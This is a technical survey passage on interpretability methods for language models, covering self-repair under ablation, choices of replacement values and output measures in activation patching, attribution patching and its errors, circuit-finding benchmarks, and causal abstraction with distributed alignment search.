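*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in missing words in any order, LLaDA and Dream. Causal tracing, MLP ablation and a gradient-based method agreed on where the models recall facts. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing also worked well in many layers with low tracing scores. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact, because averages over many facts can correlate even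 if the results for individual facts don't.

Researchers still use such averages to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a paper on an editing method, traces 100 facts in each of six models and edits the block of layers with the largest total effect. In Qwen3, the effect peaked at layer 8 before instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and at layer 14 after it, so a result for one version of a model may not apply to another. For Gemma 3, an image and text model, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing the traced layers beat editing the last three layers on four of five measures. Most of the gains were under half a point, and the last layers are a weak comparison. Trying the edit at several layers is a more direct way to choose among them.

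### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied "Mary" to the output, and one head that had worked against the correct answer began to support it. The three ablated heads had the largest direct effect on the answer in the unmodified model, but a researcher who looked only at the 5% drop would conclude that they were almost irrelevant.

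This kind of compensation is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer at a time and compared each layer's total and direct effects on the top answer's logit. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also harm later layers that depend on it.

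Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. They occurred even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause.

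Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual heads on ordinary training text instead of selected prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads in several model families. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

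Some of it comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and D is the change in the head's direct effect, then with all other components held fixed:

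change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it changes the normalisation divisor from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so normalisation restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5 even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation removes this compensation.

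Erasure accounts for another part of the apparent repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds. The head's net contribution is 0.3, so ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though the small drop looks like repair. In Rushing and Nanda's experiments, a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

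*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, a counterweight like the neuron in this example. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that there was a single explanation. If the counterweight explanation is right, a later component's response should change linearly with the strength of the ablation. This held for 68 of 81 later neurons and directions in four models, all on one task about judging factual statements.

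Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in unmodified models from five of seven families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, yet it has the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, so this correction between neighbouring layers can't explain all self-repair.

Self-repair isn't universal either. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN 2.5, performance often recovered after a later layer was removed, but typically not after an early layer was removed.

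A small ablation effect doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because the rest of the model may replace what the component did or may already have been cancelling it. Measuring the component's direct effect helps to distinguish these cases from one where the component does nothing. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, the next step is to look for later components whose contributions changed and ablate them too. A component with a small direct effect may still matter, because it can work entirely through other components, as the heads that steer the Name Mover Heads do.

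Large effects are safer to interpret than small ones. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones normally still show large effects. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misjudged, because some are repaired more than others.

Redundancy also makes it hard to show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the logit difference fell by the same amount in both. It did when they chose the heads at random or by type. When they searched for the worst combinations, the circuit's logit difference and the model's were up to 3.09 apart, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 in the intact model. The circuit reproduced most of the model's normal behaviour but left out components that could take over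 when others were removed.

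## Choosing the replacement value and measuring the effect

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the result depends on that value. Two researchers can ablate the same attention head on the same prompts and disagree about its importance because one wrote zeros and the other wrote an average. The output measure they choose can also change which heads look important.

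### What each replacement value tests

| Replacement | Question it poses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component wrote nothing? | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Dataset mean | What if it wrote the same average on every prompt? | The average keeps whatever the prompts have in common |
| Value from another prompt | What if it had processed that prompt instead? | The answer depends on the prompt chosen |
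| Gaussian noise | What if the input were scrambled? | The answer depends on the amount of noise |
| Learned constant | How well could the model do without this component's information? | Each component needs its own training |
| Added or scaled direction | What if the activation contained more of this? | The answer depends on the strength |

Suppose a neuron averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and feeds a unit with weight 0.5 and bias −5. The unit averages 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting the neuron to its mean puts the unit at 0, while setting it to zero puts the unit at −5, ten standard deviations below its average. Zero is an extreme value here because the rest of the network was trained with values near 10.

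Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled for this reason. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares the mean with zeros when cutting a model down to the components that matter for one task. The smaller model had to keep more components to perform well with zeros than with the mean.

The mean can also be a value that the activation never takes. A neuron that is 0 on half of the prompts and 20 on the other half has a mean of 10. Averaging preserves information that all the prompts share, too. If every prompt in the dataset asks for a name, the mean activation still carries the information that the answer is a name, so mean ablation will not identify the components that supply it.

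Taking the value from another prompt lets us ask a more precise question. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts from the previous section shows where the model handles the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian translation of the prompt to find where the model represents the language. If one prompt asks for the landmark's city and the other for its country, patching shows which components determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

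If the source is a random prompt, the patch deletes information about the current prompt and also inserts information about another one. Li and Janson (2024) call this insertion spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. For example, if a head's output in the Colosseum prompt is replaced with its output from a sentence about Mozart, later layers receive a mixture of the two subjects. The model may then fail because of the conflict, even if it could have answered correctly without the head.

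Li and Janson propose replacing the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component is set to a

The loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. The search for a\* starts from the mean and uses gradient descent to reduce the loss. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than a\*, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average over the constants it might pick, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random prompts must therefore come from spoofing, because the optimal constant deletes just as much information about the prompt.

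The extra damage can be large. Li and Janson ablated heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence from the previous section, where the correct answer is "Mary". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a value from a random prompt, and 33% as much as the mean. It did 89% as much damage as a value from a matched prompt (the same sentence with other names). The choice of replacement value also changed the ranking of components. The rank correlation with the matched-prompt results was 0.91 for the optimal constant and 0.59 for zero.

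Optimal ablation can make a component look less important than it is. The constant contains no information about the individual prompt, but training can fit it to regularities in the dataset. If 80% of the prompts have the same answer, training may find a constant that promotes this answer.

Adding or scaling a direction tests whether more of some quantity would change the output, without removing anything, so a single strength gives a limited picture. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses a default multiplier of 1 for its steering direction, while *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply features by up to 15. Multiplying our example neuron by 15 would set it to about 150, or 140 standard deviations above its mean. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak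 evidence about the model's normal behaviour, a problem that a later section discusses.

### Noise or a different prompt

Denoising experiments need a corrupted run. Meng and colleagues created theirs by adding noise to the subject's embeddings, but a researcher can also replace the subject with a similar one of the same length. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether this choice matters.

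Their first experiment used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They corrupted the subject by either swapping it or adding noise, then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak was barely noticeable with a swapped subject. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. Meng and colleagues' finding that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLPs therefore depends partly on how they corrupted the prompt. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens produced the sharper peak.

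In the second experiment, the researchers used 500 prompts to look for the heads in GPT-2 small that complete the sentence about Mary and John. They found different sets of heads with the two kinds of corruption, whichever measure they used.

Part of the reason seems to be that noise both removes information and disrupts the mechanism. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave, on average, 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads switched their attention to "John". With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that steer this attention, they recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49), so a researcher who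 used only noise would underestimate these earlier heads.

Li and Janson tried a third option for tracing facts in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. When they restored five attention layers at a time at the last token, the largest recovery was 42.6%, compared with 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, average recovery was 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. Noise made these attention results more diffuse, whereas it had made Zhang and Nanda's MLP results more concentrated, so no simple correction can convert results obtained with noise into those obtained with another replacement.

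The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever a suitable prompt exists, and using noise only when the tokens can't be aligned.

The researcher also has to decide which tokens to swap. Changing the second "John" missed most of the three Name Mover Heads, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three under almost every combination of corruption and measure. It is therefore worth trying several corruptions, even if one already gives a clear result.

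### Choosing a measure of the output

Three measures are common for a prompt whose correct answer is "Mary":

- Logit difference: logit("Mary") − logit("John")
- Probability: P("Mary")
- KL divergence: the sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P_patched(t)), which is 0 if the two runs make identical predictions

Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream. A head that adds 2 to the logit difference will therefore add about 2 whatever the other heads output, but its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting logit difference. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers, this head would raise the probability of "Mary" from 0.2% to 1.8% from a starting logit difference of −6, and from 27% to 73% from a starting difference of −1.

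Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the probability of the original answer averaged 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect, which required a drop of 2.7 points. Patching one of the two heads known to oppose the correct answer lowered the probability by only 2.2 points, so that head went undetected. When they replaced all the names, the original answer's probability fell to 0.05% and this measure missed both heads, though the logit difference still detected them.

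The measure also affects which token positions look important. In the GPT-2 XL experiment with swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.3 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.2 times when measured by logit difference.

Anything that changes both answers' logits equally cancels out in a logit difference. This is useful if a head raises the score of every name and the researcher wants to know how the model chooses between two of them. KL divergence covers the full set of predictions, so it includes the effect of such a head, along with changes unrelated to that choice. It suits experiments that test whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour as a whole.

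Accuracy is a poor metric for finding the components that matter. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and each of five heads accounts for 1 of the difference. Restoring one head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference to −1, so the answer is still wrong. Removing one head from the clean run lowers it to 2, so the answer is still right. Judged by accuracy, none of the five heads would seem to matter. Accuracy is more useful at the end of a study, for checking whether the proposed circuit gets the answer right.

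Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses a logit-scale measure for patching because it gives a steadier score, and uses probabilities only to describe the output layer.

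### Normalising and averaging

Prompts differ in how confident the model is, so researchers usually divide the effect of a patch by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one is −2 and the patched one is 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6, so the patch recovers 60% of the gap. The formula also works for outputs other than logit differences. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* applies it to a model that predicts numbers from tables.

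Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the logit difference is the sum of the contributions of two heads:

| | Head A | Head B | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 5 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Restore A only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Restore B only | −2 | −2 | −4 | −0.4 |

Head B makes the correct answer less likely in the clean run. Restoring A without B therefore gives a score above 1, and restoring B alone lowers the score. Neither result is an error, but scores above 1 at every layer, as in the earlier StableLM-2 example, are a reason to check the code.

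A score between 0 and 1 can also be misleading. If a patch damages the model so badly that it can no longer distinguish the two names, the logit difference rises from −2 to about 0, which gives a score of 0.4. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two answers separately. If the score rose only because "John" became less likely, the patch may not have restored anything.

Patching and removing the same component can also lead to different conclusions about its effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that every single-component patch can flip a model's decision even if no single-component removal does. For example, suppose the decision depends on the sign of a score, and two components contribute −0.5 each, for a total of −1. Removing either one leaves −0.5, so the decision stays the same. Replacing either one with a source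 value that contributes 1 gives 0.5, which flips the decision. The results differ because a patch changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions in the two runs, whereas removal only subtracts its current contribution.

The normalised score is unreliable when the corruption has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. In one test in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the model absorbed the corruption before it reached the patched layers, so the corrupted run performed as well as the clean one. The paper lists the recovery as 1.00 "by definition", but the patch had nothing to repair, so the score is not evidence about those layers.

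Small denominators can also distort an average. Suppose one prompt pair has the values above and a score of 0.6. Another has a clean value of 0.5, a corrupted value of 0.3 and a patched value of −0.1, which gives a score of −2. The average of the two scores is −0.7. Summing the numerators and denominators separately before dividing gives (3 − 0.4) / (5 + 0.2) = 0.5, which is more sensible because the second pair's clean and corrupted values barely differ. Li and Janson also average the numerator and denominator separately.

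A component can also matter even when its average effect is zero. For example, a head might raise the logit difference by 1 on half of the prompts and lower it by 1 on the other half. Plotting the effect on each prompt reveals this. To see how much an average depends on the particular prompts, a researcher can resample the prompts with replacement many times and recompute the average for each sample.

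### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Patching components one at a time requires a separate forward pass for each. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all of these effects together:

estimated effect = (source activation − base activation) × gradient of the measure at the base activation

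For a vector, the researcher multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and a single backward pass, however many sites there are.

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the base value and the source value. For example, y = ReLU(a − 1) is 0 when a is below 1 and a − 1 otherwise. If a moves from 0 to 3, y rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0. If a moves from 3 to 0, the gradient at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is −3 × 1 = −3, but the true change is −2.

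Kramár and colleagues found that such false negatives happen often in attention. When a head gives nearly all of its attention to one token, a slight change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But a query from another prompt may still redirect the attention completely. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

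False negatives also arise when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. A modest error that puts the indirect effect at −1 makes the estimated total zero. To reduce these errors, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. This helps less when a study averages over many prompts, because the cancellation usually affects only some of them.

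Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with far less computation than patching them one by one, and AtP\* usually improved on it. They recommend ranking the components by estimated effect, then actually patching the top ones to expose false positives. To look for false negatives, they patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to bound any effect they might have missed. They also take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, so that effects in opposite directions can't cancel.

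In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the method's error on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. Most of the error came from the network's response further downstream, and the function's curvature right next to the patched component barely predicted it. They argue that AtP\* falls short because it corrects only for what happens close to the component, but they did not include it in their comparison.

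Their own correction uses one more backward pass to calculate how fast the gradient changes along the path from base to source. It can also divide that path into several steps. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, the error fell from 18% to 12% with one step and to 3% with five. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

The ReLU example shows why using several steps helps. At a = 0, the gradient is zero and isn't changing, so the one-step correction still gives 0. With five steps, we calculate the gradient at 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The last three gradients are 1, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, close to the true value of 2.

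On factual recall, the error stayed between 32% and 64% even with five steps. Zhang and Wang created the source prompts for this task by inserting a random token, a cruder change than swapping names. Still, anyone using attribution patching to find where a model recalls facts should check the main results with real patches.

RelP, another variant, replaces the gradient with a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides its score among the inputs of each layer according to fixed rules. Poupart used TDHook to test how well RelP and other attribution methods correlate with activation patching in GPT-2. Only methods closely related to the gradient correlated well, and RelP's results depended on the choice of rules. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, because a method that overestimates every effect tenfold would still correlate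 perfectly.

### Which methods find circuits best

Comparing methods across papers is hard because, as Mueller and colleagues note in their survey, most studies devise their own evaluations. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark with four tasks and four main models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. In the part on circuits, each method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, patches the rest with values from a matched prompt, and calculates a version of the normalised score:

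faithfulness = (circuit − everything patched) / (full model − everything patched)

It does this for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. One of its two summary measures is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, arithmetic | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
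| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching, matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| The same for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

The version with averaged gradients did best overall. It calculates the gradient at five points between the two inputs, for much the same reason that steps help in the ReLU example. Ranking whole components did badly, probably because keeping one component means keeping all of its connections.

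Patching each connection exactly was excellent on GPT-2 but poor on Qwen, even though this is the method that attribution patching approximates. Mueller, Geiger and their co-authors suggest they used too few prompts for this slow method. They also note that it tests each connection separately, so it can miss combinations like the AND and OR gates in the previous section.

Matched prompts beat both means and optimal constants in these tests, but the benchmark also uses matched prompts to score the circuits, which gives them an advantage. The team also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could check the rankings against it. On that model, attribution patching scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with matched prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is only one artificial model, but the result suggests that matched prompts did better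 in the earlier tests partly because of the scoring method.

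## Testing what a representation encodes

Patching can show that the activation at a site affects the model's output without showing what that activation represents. If restoring an activation brings back the answer "Rome", the activation might encode the landmark, its country or the answer itself. Researchers can narrow this down with the interchange interventions from the first section, which compare the model with an algorithm it might be following.

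### Matching a network to an algorithm

The framework for these comparisons is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for finding simple algorithms that faithfully describe a network. A test has four steps:

1. State the algorithm and name its intermediate variables.
2. Assign each variable to a site in the network. This assignment is called an alignment.
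3. Choose a base input and a source input, and calculate what the algorithm would answer on the base input if one variable had its value from the source input.
4. Set the corresponding site in the base run to its activation from the source run, and check whether the network gives the same answer.

We can try this on the two networks from the first section that add three numbers i, j and k. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a subtotal S = i + j and then returns S + k. We align S with unit 1.

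| Base input | Source input | Algorithm's answer with S from the source | Two-step adder, unit 1 set | Copying adder, unit 1 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 12 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 3 + 6 = 9 | 9 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 7) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the networks' normal answers are 6 and 15, so a network can't reach 12 by repeating the answer from either run. The two-step adder gives the predicted answer every time. The copying adder matches only in the last row, where both inputs have the same subtotal and the swap should change nothing. Such pairs can still reveal a site that encodes extra information. For example, if we align S with unit 2 of the copying adder instead, the last row gives 10, because that unit also includes k.

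Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition:

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting activations must give the same values as running the algorithm with the translated intervention.

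### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely satisfy this condition on every pair of inputs, so researchers usually report a score:

interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) = pairs where the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap / all pairs tested

On the three pairs above, the two-step adder scores 100% and the copying adder 33%. If we drew all the numbers at random from 0 to 9, the copying adder would score only 6.7%, which is how often two random subtotals are equal. But on a yes-or-no task, a network that ignores the swap can easily score 50% or more. An IIA of 70% may therefore be strong on one task and weak on another.

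An average also hides where the algorithm fails. An IIA of 80% could mean that the algorithm fits every type of input fairly well, or that it fits four types perfectly and a fifth not at all. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the results on individual pairs to divide the inputs into a region where the algorithm fits well and one where it doesn't. They then look for what distinguishes the two regions, which can suggest a better algorithm.

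*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, not how the algorithm computes it. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high IIA supports the alignment on the pairs tested but doesn't establish an exact match. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes this kind of test as "what-then-where", because the researcher picks an algorithm first and then searches for it in the network. A researcher who stops after one success won't know whether a different algorithm would have scored just as well.

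### Variables that lie along directions

In the two-step adder, one unit encodes only the subtotal. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron can contribute to several variables. Suppose a site has two neurons, with activations (2, 0) in the base run and (0, 4) in the source run. Later layers use the sum of the two activations as one variable and their difference as another. These variables lie along the axes (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees.

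| | Neurons | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Source run | (0, 4) | 4 | −4 |
| Swap the first rotated coordinate | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Swap the first neuron | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the first rotated coordinate changes the sum to its value in the source run and keeps the difference from the base run, as intended. Swapping the first neuron changes both the sum and the difference to values that neither run had.

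For a site with many neurons, let the columns of a matrix U be k perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is then:

h_new = h_base + U Uᵀ (h_source − h_base)

In the example, U is the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (−2, 4), and its part along U is (1, 1). Adding this to the base gives (3, 1). With one direction, the formula matches the earlier write along a direction, with the new value taken from the source run. If the directions span the whole activation space, the formula reduces to ordinary activation patching.

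The choice of axes can reverse a conclusion. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a small network that computes "p AND q" after rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees. It answers "true" if its two hidden units add up to more than 1.8. With (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source, an AND algorithm that takes p from the source should answer "true". But replacing the base's first hidden unit with the source's gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false". If we undo the rotation before the swap and restore it afterwards, the total is 1.88 and the network answers "true". A researcher who tests only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent p separately.

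### Training the rotation

In a real model, nobody knows the right axes in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find them by gradient descent. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the rotation changes:

1. Draw a base and a source input, and calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap.
2. Run the model on both inputs, rotate the two activations at the site, swap the chosen coordinates and rotate back.
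3. Let the base run continue, and measure how far the model's prediction is from the algorithm's answer.
4. Compute the gradient of this error with respect to the rotation, and adjust the rotation while keeping its axes perpendicular.
5. After training, measure IIA on new pairs.

The method, as Grant and colleagues describe it in their paper on divergent representations, assumes that the activation splits into one subspace per variable and another for everything else. This last subspace keeps its base value. In practice, a researcher can learn just the directions to be swapped. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, trains only a matrix of k directions, like U above.

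Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that takes four items and answers whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They found an alignment with 100% IIA for an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately. They also reached 100% IIA on a language task, with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But that variable's subspace could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the model had stored both words rather than the relation between them. Even after a perfect score, it is therefore worth checking whether a variable can be broken into simpler parts.

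### A price test in Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of directions beforehand. For an activation with 1,024 numbers, a complete search would mean training up to 1,024 rotations. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number too. It gives every rotated coordinate a weight that determines how much of its value comes from the source:

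weight of coordinate n = sigmoid((n − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − n)/β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The boundaries b₁ and b₂ are learned, and β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. With boundaries at 0 and 100, coordinate 50 starts with a weight of 0.53 and coordinate 150 with 0.26. By the end, these weights are practically 1 and 0, so coordinate 50 is swapped almost completely and coordinate 150 hardly at all.

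The team applied this to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt asks the model to say yes if a price lies between two limits and no otherwise. Alpaca gets 85% of these questions right. The team tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

Suppose the base has limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50, while the source has limits of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The correct answer to both is "no", but the source price is above its lower limit and the base price is below its upper limit. If we replace only the base's value for "above the lower limit" with the source's, the algorithm outputs "yes", an answer the model can't get by copying either run.

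For each algorithm, the researchers trained rotations on 20,000 examples at seven layers and a range of token positions. They tested on 1,000 new examples and reported the best of three training runs. The table shows the highest IIA across all sites, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Variable in the algorithm | Random rotation | Best trained rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.50 | 0.90 |
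| The same, plus: is it below the upper limit? | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The pair of limits | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first two algorithms fit about as well as Alpaca's accuracy allows. (IIA can slightly exceed this accuracy if a swap corrects an error.) They are compatible, since the second only adds a variable to the first. The other two fit worse but still beat a random rotation, so the results count against them without ruling them out. Wu and colleagues also caution that a failed search doesn't prove that a variable is absent, because the model might encode it non-linearly.

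The transfer tests are more convincing than the main scores. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94, and it scored 0.95 on limits of $2.51 and $5.51 without retraining. Rotations for the two-variable algorithm scored 0.83 both when irrelevant sentences preceded the prompt and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". A direction that only pushed the model towards the word "Yes" would probably have failed the "True" or "False" test.

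As a control, the researchers ran the same search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. IIA still reached 69% at some tokens, close to the 66% expected from always giving the most common answer, but it fell to 0% in the transfer tests. Training a rotation can therefore find apparent structure even in a random model, and testing the rotation under new conditions helps reveal when this has happened.

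### Directions the model doesn't normally use

Like the trained direction in the earlier pyvene example, a direction found by DAS may control the answer without being one that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x:

- hidden units = (x, 0, x)
- output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

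Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero in normal runs. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a source run on 5 into a base run on 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap appears to transfer the input perfectly, but it leaves unit 3 unchanged and uses the difference in unit 1 to make unit 2 nonzero.

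The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, so that swapping it should make the model choose the wrong name. They trained one such direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on the output. The researchers repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that lies in such dimensions.

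| What the patch replaces | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

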